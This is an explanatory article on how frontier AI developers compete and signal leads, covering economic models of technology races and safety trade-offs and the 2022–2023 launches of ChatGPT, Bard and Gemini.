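# Competition among frontier AI developers and the perception of who is ahead

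## What it means for an AI developer to be ahead

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence models. They compete to build the best model and to convince the public that they are ahead. A company counts as a frontier developer while its best model is at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, so the group changes over time.

Six developers come up most often. OpenAI, under Sam Altman, makes the GPT models and released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic, under Dario Amodei, makes Claude and first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, made the Llama models and now makes Muse. Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok and has belonged to his rocket company SpaceX since February 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Five Little Pigs*. DeepSeek, a Chinese company under Liang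 Wenfeng, publishes the weights of its models (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can download and run them.

An AI developer can lead by one measure while trailing by another. None of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI has defined in a filing what winning the AI race would mean, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*.

### Five kinds of lead

A developer can be ahead in several ways. It may have the best released model, meaning the highest-scoring one that customers can use, or the best internal model, which only its own staff and perhaps a few testers have tried. It may have the most computing power, a resource that limits how large a model a developer can train and how many customers it can serve. It may have the most revenue or the most users, and different companies often lead on these two measures. It may also have a perceived lead,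 which means that customers, investors, staff, governments or rivals believe it is ahead. A capability lead is narrower and means the distance between one developer's best model and a rival's on a stated measure.

Late November 2026 is a good moment to look at, because the five came apart.

Start with released models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post of November 26, had Anthropic and OpenAI level at about 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organization Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks. The two models at the top were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. (Epoch's staff also tried both on real tasks from their own office, and neither met the standard they set for an employee.)

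Nobody outside the companies could say who had the best internal model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just published a chart on which an unreleased model predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra. But each laboratory runs that test on its own data, as Parekh notes, so an outsider cannot compare OpenAI's figure with one from Anthropic.

Which developer leads in computing power depends on whether one counts data centers or contracts to buy computing. SpaceX, the parent of xAI, owned the largest single AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But xAI's Grok 4.5, released in July, scored more than eight points below Anthropic's best model in the index table that Epoch AI published with its study of the trend. In contracts, Anthropic had committed to buying about $895 billion of computing and OpenAI about $750 billion, by Parekh's figures. Google has another advantage, since it designs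 its own AI chips.

Anthropic led on revenue, taking in $17 billion in the third quarter against OpenAI's $10 billion, according to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, an opinion piece in Fortune (Pejic, 2026). The size of that lead is less certain, because the companies prefer to quote annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. Parekh gives $81 billion for Anthropic and says OpenAI "is headed to" about $70 billion. People familiar with OpenAI's finances told the Wall Street Journal that the company ended November at $50 billion, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, reprinted in Hindustan Times. The Journal's figure is the better one to use because it covers a month that had already happened.

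ChatGPT still led among consumers, though Pejic thinks its lead was shrinking fast. A year earlier, it had 910 million monthly users to Gemini's 345 million, according to Sensor Tower figures in *OpenAI faces a make-or-break year in 2026*, an Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times.

A developer's reputation for being ahead can depend on the criteria an observer uses. Parekh wrote on November 26 that the frontier had become a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Eight days later, Pejic used the same phrase for Anthropic and Google. Parekh was weighing current model scores, sales and valuations, while Pejic was asking who could still raise money in two years and ruled out OpenAI on that basis.

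Reputations had also changed quickly before that. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, from the spring of 2026, OpenAI looked unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, Google then became the company to beat, and Anthropic had taken Google's place by that spring.

### Why a developer wants to look ahead

Money is the most obvious reason. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of capital, and investors supply it according to what they expect the company to become. Pejic claims that cash often translates "linearly" into model quality. That is surely too strong, since Meta and xAI have had plenty of cash without a proportional gain in quality, but even a weaker link can make investors' beliefs self-reinforcing. If they believe a company is ahead, it can raise money on good terms, buy more computing power and train a better model, which confirms the belief. The reverse can also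 happen. Pejic worries that a public offering at a disappointing price would leave OpenAI with less to spend and weaken its case to future investors.

A business customer that picks the wrong supplier can spend millions on a model that is out of date by the end of the quarter. Several managers told Axios that their IT teams were avoiding long commitments so that they could switch. This makes a good reputation valuable but fragile, because customers without long contracts can leave as soon as opinion changes.

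OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026. Annualized revenue then barely moved for two months and ended November nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. The Journal's sources put much of the blame on the lackluster debut of GPT-6.2, even though GPT-6.2 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index that month. If the sources are right, a top score did not make up for a launch that users found underwhelming. They are anonymous and were explaining a missed target after the fact, so their account should be treated with some caution.

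There is less evidence about recruits. According to a Fortune headline that ran beside Pejic's article, Amodei asks new hires to tell the rival companies they turned down why they did so, on the theory that a rival who hears it five times gets sick of it. He evidently thinks reputation among engineers is worth working on. But their reasons may have nothing to do with who has the best model, since a company can also attract people by seeming more careful than the others.

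Seeming to be ahead may also give a company influence with governments. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* estimates that the United States has roughly ten times China's computing power and a lead of about seven months in model capability. It argues that even a lead this short matters because it gives American officials and companies time to strengthen their defenses before rivals have the same capabilities. An official who accepts that argument has a reason to listen to whichever company seems to be in front. How much influence a company gains this way is hard to establish. Amodei and Google's Sundar Pichai both attended a White House meeting on AI in September 2026, but the heads of large companies get such invitations for many reasons.

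### Why it may prefer to look behind

Appearing to be behind can also help a developer, mostly with people who can change the rules or the budget. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that bans on shipments of advanced chips were. This was very likely true, but somebody who wanted the bans lifted would also be expected to say it, and the words alone don't show whether he meant to describe the problem or to influence policy. American companies can similarly argue that a pause or a strict rule at home would hand the advantage to a Chinese laboratory, an argument that is most persuasive when the American lead looks small.

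If money buys capability, then money can close a gap between developers, and a developer that is behind can cite the gap when asking its backers for more funding. The risk is that the backers may decide to fund another developer instead.

A company that looks too far ahead can also make people nervous. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the bigger concern would be a single laboratory becoming dominant. So a developer may want its customers to think it is winning and its regulators to think the contest is close. But an incentive to look behind doesn't prove that a company has exaggerated its weakness.

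### Costly signals and cheap talk

Developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate their position, so it helps to distinguish costly signals from cheap talk. A costly signal is an act that people believe because someone who did not mean it would lose a lot by doing it. Cheap talk is a claim that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether it is true or false.

Anthropic's $895 billion of computing commitments are a fair example of a costly signal, because a company that privately expected to fall behind and lose its customers would be signing up for bills it could not pay. But the signal is weaker than the sum suggests. Outsiders can infer that the managers expect demand to grow, but not that their model is the best today. The managers also would not bear all of the loss if the bet failed, since a good part would fall on investors and suppliers. OpenAI signed for about $750 billion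 while its finance chief, Sarah Friar, privately questioned whether it could fund future computing contracts if revenue did not speed up, according to a report in The Information that Axios cites.

Musk's reply to an essay that Amodei published in September 2026 is an example of cheap talk. Amodei argued that the industry must slow the pace of model improvement, and Musk shared the essay with the words "Dario is right". The post committed xAI to nothing, and Musk could have written it whether or not he intended to slow down. Altman went a little further and promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, though that promise becomes a burden only once the evaluators arrive. IBTimes Australia points out that launches continued as before in the first week of October.

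Outsiders can check a developer's claims about a released model. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it described the model's evaluation results as state of the art. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the model second to Claude Fable 5.1 on its own index on September 4, then reported a tie five days later. A company that overstates a released model's performance can expect a correction within days. Outsiders can't run the same checks on an unreleased model, so a company risks less by exaggerating its performance.

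### Turning points into months

An index gives a lead in points, which mean little to most readers. A simple rule turns them into time:

lag in years = score gap ÷ yearly rise of the best score

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 165 for a rival. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, a two-point lead equals about 1.6 months of progress.

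The answer assumes a steady trend, but the best score rose by only about 8 points a year before April 2024. At that pace, the same two points would take three months to gain. A later Epoch AI estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024 hardly changes the result, giving 1.7 months.

The more serious problem is that the rule treats the scores as exact. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, runs from 158.9 to 164.7. That is almost six points, or more than four and a half months at the same rate, so an apparent lead of 1.6 months could easily not be real.

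The rule also does not predict when a follower will catch up. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on November 18, 2025, with 153.1 points, 2.8 more than OpenAI's best, which put OpenAI 2.2 months behind by the rule. OpenAI passed Google 23 days later with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 155.1. Google was then two points behind, or 1.6 months. Google came within half a point in February 2026, well inside the margin of error, but by early August, nearly eight months after it lost first place, no Google model in Epoch's table had reached 155.1.

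## Early models of technology races and what they predict

A company that loses first place has to decide whether catching up is worth the money. Economists were already studying this decision around 1980, usually using the example of a patent race, in which two firms pay for research and the first to make the discovery gets the patent. Later researchers added the possibility that the winner's technology causes a disaster. In their models, a follower can also save time by skipping precautions.

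### Why a small lead can be enough

In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a tiny head start can end a race almost immediately. In their simplest example, two equally able firms pay the same running cost for research, but one starts slightly before the other. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with the time it has spent on research. A firm working alone would make a profit on average, but if both firms stay in until one succeeds, both expect to lose money.

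B gives up at once, however short A's head start. If both firms kept going, A would be the first to have enough experience to expect a profit from staying in, even against a competitor. From then on A would never quit, while B, with less experience, would still expect a loss and would have to leave. Both firms can foresee this, so B has no reason to spend money in the meantime. The economists call this ε-preemption, where ε (epsilon) stands for an arbitrarily small lead.

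Because discovery involves luck, B may have had almost as good a chance of winning as A. B still drops out, because it needs some hope of becoming the favorite to stay in the race, and it has none when A gains experience exactly as fast as it does.

A follower can hope to win if it can leapfrog the leader, meaning overtake it in accumulated knowledge. This can happen when research has several stages, such as when firms must make a preliminary discovery before they can work on a patentable design. A firm that is behind may get lucky and make the preliminary discovery first, and its rival may then quit. Depending on the costs and the odds, the follower drops out immediately, tries for a limited time, or keeps going unless the leader finishes the preliminary stage early.

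A follower can also leapfrog the leader if the leader sees the follower's progress only after a delay. In this version of the model, a firm can do nothing in a given period, take one step toward the patent, or take two steps at more than double the cost of one. If both firms finish in the same period, the one that has taken more steps wins. If they have taken the same number, each has an even chance of winning.

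Suppose the patent is worth 10, one step costs 0.5 and two steps taken at once cost 2. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader takes a single step, the follower can tie by sprinting (taking both steps at once), which earns it an average of 5 for a cost of 2. If the leader also sprints, the follower has wasted its money. Each firm would do worse if its rival could predict its move, so both choose at random, with odds that make the other indifferent between its options. With these numbers, the leader takes the single step 40% of the time and sprints 60% of the time, while the follower gives up 70% of the time and sprints 30% of the time.

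A follower two or more steps behind always drops out. The shorter the delay, the smaller the gap that makes a follower quit. With no delay, the result is again ε-preemption, where any lead, however small, is enough to make the follower quit. A more valuable patent keeps a close follower in the race longer.

The version with delays is closer to the situation of AI developers, who can hide their progress by keeping their best models internal for months. AI developers also have no single patent to win, and the lead can change within weeks. This happened between Google and OpenAI in late 2025, and neither company dropped out.

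Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the eventual winner often behaves as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner's behavior, if at all, only in the first stage. Who wins depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient and efficient each one is, and how far each has to go. Rivalry matters more in their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), which adds technological uncertainty. In that model, the leader makes greater efforts than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, got a similar result from a two-stage race, in which both firms work harder if the follower catches up.

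Laboratory experiments give these predictions mixed support. An experiment on Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, published under the same title, *Racing with uncertainty*, found that leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. If followers give up, the race should approach a monopoly as the gap widens, but it did not. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), which reports a more recent experiment, found that average effort was highest when the players were tied. The idea that close races are intense therefore has better support than the idea that followers quit.

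### A race in which the winner can cause a disaster

The worst outcome in a patent race is wasted money. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race to build the first truly powerful AI, in which carelessness could harm everyone.

In their model, each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu). Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

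A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Taking full precautions lowers the score by exactly one point, so a lead of 0.2 equals a fifth of that loss. Nobody knows how to convert points on the Epoch Capabilities Index into this scale. The model can be used to predict whether a change raises or lowers the risk, but not to estimate the probability that a real company causes a disaster.

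If every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D, how safe can the leader be without losing the race?

If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Its expected payoff from barely winning is therefore about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e) × s, because the leader's project succeeds with probability s and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. Cutting corners pays when

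s − D > (1 − e) × s, or in other words s > D ÷ e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as D ÷ e without giving the second team a reason to undercut it. It has no reason to go lower, because it is already winning and would only add risk. Since safety can't exceed 1, the result is

leader's safety = min(1, D ÷ e).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team could win with safety just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the second team would choose the lower safety level. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, the leader can choose complete safety, and the probability of disaster is zero.

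The leader cuts corners because the follower could overtake it, even though the follower never builds anything. A narrower lead or greater enmity makes the leader less careful. If two teams are exactly level and feel any enmity, the rule sets safety at zero and makes disaster certain. That result is hard to take literally, because the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were level on Epoch's index in November 2026 and both companies still tested their models for dangers.

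### More information and more teams

Armstrong and colleagues also modeled the case where no team knows any team's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning a little, but adds risk if it would have won anyway. With n teams, these effects balance at a safety level of µ ÷ (e × n), again with a maximum of 1.

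If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x ÷ (e × n − e + 1), up to the same maximum. More capable teams are more careful because they expect to win without taking risks.

These are the probabilities of disaster that the paper's formulas give for two teams:

| Maximum capability (µ) and enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
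|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. But when capability matters little and enmity is moderate, as in the bottom row, teams can be safer knowing everything than knowing only about themselves. The body of the paper acknowledges such cases, although the abstract says that danger increases the more teams know about each other.

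This happens because a team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when that capability is low, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, the winner takes risks if the second team is close behind, no matter how capable both teams are. As µ grows, the second team is still fairly often close behind, but it becomes rare for every team to be weak.

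Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. With µ = 2, enmity of 0.5 and public capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 23% to 45%. Adding teams can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At µ = 5, the probability is 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to have low capability. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and building trust between those that remain.

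*Racing to the precipice* assumes a finishing line, but AI may not have one. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) reports the objection that capabilities will keep improving, with no point at which anyone can say they have won. It also quotes a sceptic who doubts that people will ever race "with no thought to safety". The survey rejects both arguments, replying that human-level AI would already give a party that had it a huge advantage, and that a party which sacrifices safety will probably progress faster.

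The objection about the finishing line is good, at least against the assumption that one team wins everything. The doubt about recklessness is weaker, because teams in the model consider safety and usually choose more than zero. A race can also do harm even when everyone in it is careful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have to use each generation of AI systems for safety research, so they know less about safety when the next generation arrives.

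### When it helps to know how far ahead a rival is

*Racing to the precipice* assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption and finds that public information often makes a race safer.

Their model has two states racing for a dangerous military technology. The payoffs are the same, but luck now affects who wins. A quantity they call decisiveness, m, measures how much a higher score helps:

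chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × (A's score − B's score))).

If A's score is 0.1 higher, its chance of winning is about 65% when m is 6 and 99.8% when m is 60. The older model is the limiting case as m grows without bound, where the higher scorer is certain to win and the leader's safety is again min(1, D ÷ e).

States that learn about a rival may discover that they are far apart and compete less hard, or that they are nearly level and cut back sharply on safety. At high decisiveness the second effect can outweigh the first, because a small sacrifice of safety can settle the outcome. At lower decisiveness the same sacrifice improves a state's chances only slightly, so even close rivals are more careful. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was safer than private information below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above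 it. Complete ignorance was never more dangerous than private information.

Public rankings show rival AI companies how close they are to each other. That is a reason to worry for anyone who expects a small lead to be decisive, with the first company to reach some level of capability winning permanently, but someone who expects the lead to keep changing hands can welcome the rankings. So far, the competition has looked more like a contest with many rounds, although that could change if AI systems began to speed up their own development.

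Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War, including a false claim to be ahead. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the United States would decide it was too far behind to compete. But he didn't back up the claim, and the US Air Force's private estimates also put the Soviet Union far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

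South Africa kept its nuclear weapons program secret. It built six weapons by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals, who did not know how far the program had advanced.

These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it. The missile case doesn't fit it very well, because states in the model may be ignorant, but nobody deceives them and they can't choose what to reveal. AI companies choose what to reveal all the time, and bluffing like Khrushchev's is a large part of why perceived leads are worth studying.

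In the basic version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which the loser's precautions count. This makes the race more dangerous, because each state benefits less from its own caution and the loser is likely to be the less careful of the two. This version applies to frontier AI developers, since a company in third place still releases models and its safety choices matter even if it never takes the lead.

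### Whether talk of a race helps to cause one

Describing AI as a race may make people behave as if they were in one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separated the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race. They warned that either the narrative or a race could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance or increase the risk of conflict.

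Under the formula for the leader's safety, talk alone could lower safety without any change in the teams' technology. In the earlier case, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 gave safety of 0.4. If speeches and articles convince both teams that the gap is only 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2. If the gap stays at 0.2 but hostile language raises enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.25. Emery-Xu and colleagues have a related worry that hype about fast and certain progress makes a race seem more decisive than it is.

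Some people who use this language have a stake in its effects. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, argues that technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Andreessen may well have believed this, but the argument also suited people who wanted less regulation, so it is weak evidence about how close China was.

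One reply is that the rivalry exists whatever anyone calls it, because engineers and chips are scarce. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly concede this, writing that the rhetoric "also reflects real shifts in strategy". Companies were competing for a small pool of researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, rejects the word "race" in its subtitle but describes states and companies trying to keep their advantage and deny it to competitors.

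Both sides can be right. Scarce engineers and chips are enough to make companies compete, but rhetoric can still change how close a company thinks its rivals are and how bad it thinks a rival's success would be. It is much harder to show that rhetoric had this effect in a particular case, because a company that hears its rival is close may also have good evidence of its own that this is true.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in 2019 that AI developers could cooperate on safety despite competing. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, formally models a bargain in which the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, each side does better by keeping the bargain, so it needs no outside enforcement. When the rewards for being first are high, the bargain can work only for some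 sizes of gap between leader and follower.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers whether countries might pause out of self-interest. In its model, governments either stop completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The model separates the harm of losing to a rival from the harm of an AI that nobody controls, and a country that fears the uncontrolled AI much more may prefer a moratorium to a risky win. In *Racing to the precipice*, by contrast, a team with maximum enmity considers losing as bad as a disaster. Whether cooperation is possible in these models therefore depends heavily on how the modeler ranks the bad outcomes.

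### Give up or cut corners

Patent-race theory predicts that a follower with no chance of leapfrogging will give up. *Racing to the precipice* predicts that a close follower will be willing to take more risk, which forces the leader to do the same.

Much of the conflict between these models comes from the different options they give the follower. In a patent race, a firm must keep spending to stay in and has no precautions to cut, so it can limit its losses only by dropping out. In *Racing to the precipice*, staying in costs a team nothing, and it can improve its score only by being less safe. A real AI developer can either cut its research budget or shorten the testing of its next model to launch early.

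*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when a follower holds back. In its model, states can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use the technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the follower is fairly close behind, it uses the technology despite the risk. In that case, catching up makes the world safer, because a follower that has drawn level no longer needs to take that risk.

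That last result contradicts *Racing to the precipice*, in which a tie is the most dangerous position. If Stafford and colleagues are right, the most worrying developer is the one just behind the leaders, provided it thinks a rival's victory would be very bad, whereas if Armstrong and colleagues are right, it is a leader with a rival close behind. New experiments, and models by Fudenberg and Koh, addressed the question again in 2026, but by then developers had been reacting to each other's launches for more than three years.

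## ChatGPT and Google's hurried answer, 2022–2023

In the summer of 2022, Google and Anthropic each had a chatbot that impressed its engineers, but neither company would let the public use it freely. Google had announced LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) in May 2021. From August 2022, some Americans could use an app called AI Test Kitchen to try a version limited to a few set exercises.

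Google said it worried that such models make things up and can repeat hateful language, and its 2021 announcement already mentioned both problems. After ChatGPT appeared, CNBC reported that Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, had told staff that wrong answers could hurt the company's reputation more than a startup's. Google also had a commercial reason to hesitate, though how much it mattered inside the company is a guess. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that search earned Google $120 billion in the first nine months of 2022. Advertisers pay for clicks on links, which users may not need if a chatbot answers them directly.

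Anthropic had about 50 employees and no search business to protect. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but chose to use it for safety research, and did not release Claude until March 2023. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published that month, explained that Anthropic began to deploy Claude once the gap between it and the best public systems was smaller. It also warned that rapid progress could set off races in which companies deploy systems that nobody should trust.

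Amodei's later accounts focused on the race. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 Time profile, reports that Amodei wanted to avoid triggering a contest to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. In February 2026 he said on a podcast that he had worried about kicking off an "arms race", according to NDTV. These accounts call for some caution because by then the story reflected well on Anthropic. But they fit what the company wrote in 2023, so this motive has better support than most that AI companies claim.

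### Why OpenAI launched first

OpenAI started work on ChatGPT in early 2022, hoping that conversations with people would help it train its language models to do what users wanted. The testers weren't sure what to talk about. The company then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that releasing the general chatbot to the public was almost a "Hail Mary".

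That account, from eight weeks after the launch, doesn't mention a rival. In February 2023 the New York Times reported, citing people with knowledge of the company, that OpenAI's executives had feared a competitor would release a chatbot before OpenAI released GPT-4, the much stronger model it was preparing. Staff had about two weeks to get an older chatbot ready. That November, The Atlantic reported that the competitor in the rumors inside OpenAI was Anthropic.

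If that is right, keeping Claude private did not prevent the race Amodei feared, because OpenAI reacted to a rumor about it. The evidence is decent but not strong, because the sources are anonymous and The Atlantic published its article during a boardroom crisis at OpenAI, when people who had worked there were arguing about what had driven the company.

OpenAI was also raising money at the time, which suggests a third possible motive. Kahn notes that a cynic might connect the fundraising with the launch date, but OpenAI said the timing was a coincidence. The three explanations are compatible. A company with a disappointing product on the shelf, a rumored rival and investors to impress has several reasons to launch, and may not itself know which one was decisive.

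There is firmer evidence that OpenAI expected very little from the launch. Employees who knew about it bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2023) reproduces. Some safety staff didn't realize the launch had happened. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board, later said the directors learned of it from Twitter.

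ChatGPT opened to the public on November 30, 2022, and had more than a million users within five days. By some estimates it reached 100 million in January, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023). OpenAI's executives may have wanted to be first, but they thought few people would notice ChatGPT, so they can't have expected it to win them a decisive victory. OpenAI had also finished training a better model, GPT-4, in August, so its internal-public gap (the distance between its best model and its best released one) was large when ChatGPT came out.

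### The code red and the $100 billion mistake

In December 2022, the New York Times reported that Google regarded ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search business. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022), which summarizes the Times report, says that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended a series of meetings to redirect staff toward AI products. Google told its research and trust and safety teams to work on prototypes for a conference in May. It was still wary of false and toxic output, but it considered giving small groups of users early tools that met lower safety standards, with a warning.

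ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search* reports that Pichai also brought Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, into several meetings about AI. In January the Times reported on an internal presentation in which Google planned faster reviews of new products and said it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take. The presentation is unusually direct evidence that fear of a rival changed a company's attitude to safety. The evidence for a "code red" is weaker. Pichai told a podcast in March 2023 that he hadn't issued one, although he said other people at Google had probably used the words in emails. The label persisted, and when Altman declared a code red over Google's Gemini three years later, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) presented it as the same alarm with the companies' roles reversed.

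Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, before the public could use it. The next day, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, demonstrated a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he hoped Google would respond and that he wanted people "to know that we made them dance".

Microsoft risked little by provoking Google. Kahn puts Bing's share of the search market at about 3% and Google's at more than 90%, so Google would bear nearly all the losses if chatbots disrupted search. Microsoft had also worried for years that it was behind in AI. In a 2019 email that a court later made public, its technology chief, Kevin Scott, told Nadella that Microsoft was several years behind its competitors in the computing scale needed for AI. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI that summer. OpenAI's founders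 had started it in 2015 partly because they feared that Google, which had bought the laboratory DeepMind, would monopolize the technology.

On February 8, Reuters pointed out a mistake in Google's advertisement for Bard. Asked about discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope, the chatbot had answered that the telescope took the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had taken one with a different telescope in 2004. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed nearly 8% lower that day, reducing its market value by about $100 billion.

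The error can't explain the whole fall. Investors had just watched Microsoft's demonstration, and on the day of the fall Google held an event in Paris that showed little to match it. A few days later the engineer Dmitri Brereton found that Microsoft's demonstration also contained mistakes, including invented figures in a summary of a clothing company's accounts, but Microsoft's shares didn't fall comparably. So investors probably took Google's mistake as a sign that the company was panicking and behind. The fear about search turned out to be premature, since Bing's share of the market had risen by less than one percentage point by the end of 2023.

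### From Bard to Gemini

Google opened Bard to its first public users on March 21, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Google had given itself 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, according to BusinessDay, which cited Wired. Bloomberg reported in April that employees who tested Bard had found it unreliable, and one called it a "pathological liar". It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's work on responsible AI, had overruled members of her team who judged that Bard wasn't ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, and that they had decided on a limited launch with disclaimers.

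Either version fits the models in which a close follower accepts more risk. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, called the contest a "race to the bottom" and worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how they behaved. Bard led to nothing terrible, however, and inventing facts about telescopes is far less serious than the disasters in those models. The damage was mainly to Google's reputation, which the standard it lowered had mainly been meant to protect.

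In April 2023, Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind, under DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis. Pichai said the merger would speed up progress. The two labs had duplicated some work and had to share Google's computing power, so merging them would have made sense even without ChatGPT. But the timing suggests that pressure from OpenAI was the deciding factor.

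The merged laboratory announced its first major model, Gemini, on December 6. In a promotional video, the model appeared to chat aloud with a person in real time about drawings and hand gestures. Bloomberg reported the next day that no such conversation had taken place, and that Google's staff had shown the model still images from the footage and typed their questions. In one scene, the model seems to recognize a game of rock, paper, scissors from hand movements alone, but the typed question had included the hint that it was a game. Google had published the real prompts in a separate blog post, but its note under the video disclosed only that it had shortened the answers and reduced the delays.

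Google's main numerical claim also needed a second look. It advertised a score of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, the largest version, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and set it beside 86.4% for GPT-4. The two models had taken the exam in different ways. Google's technical report contains the like-for-like scores:

| How the model took the exam | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
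| 32 reasoned attempts at each question | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini was ahead by one method and behind by the other. Google had labeled the methods in its table, so the comparison wasn't a lie, but it made a near draw look like a clear win. Customers couldn't check for themselves until Google released Gemini Ultra in February 2024.

### Why Google looked so far behind

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and the "T" in its name, in 2017. Google was still producing a lot of research when ChatGPT took off. The Economist's *The race of the AI labs heats up* mentions a paper it published in late January 2023 on a model that could create music. But OpenAI had a product anyone could try, which helped its reputation far more than another paper could help Google's.

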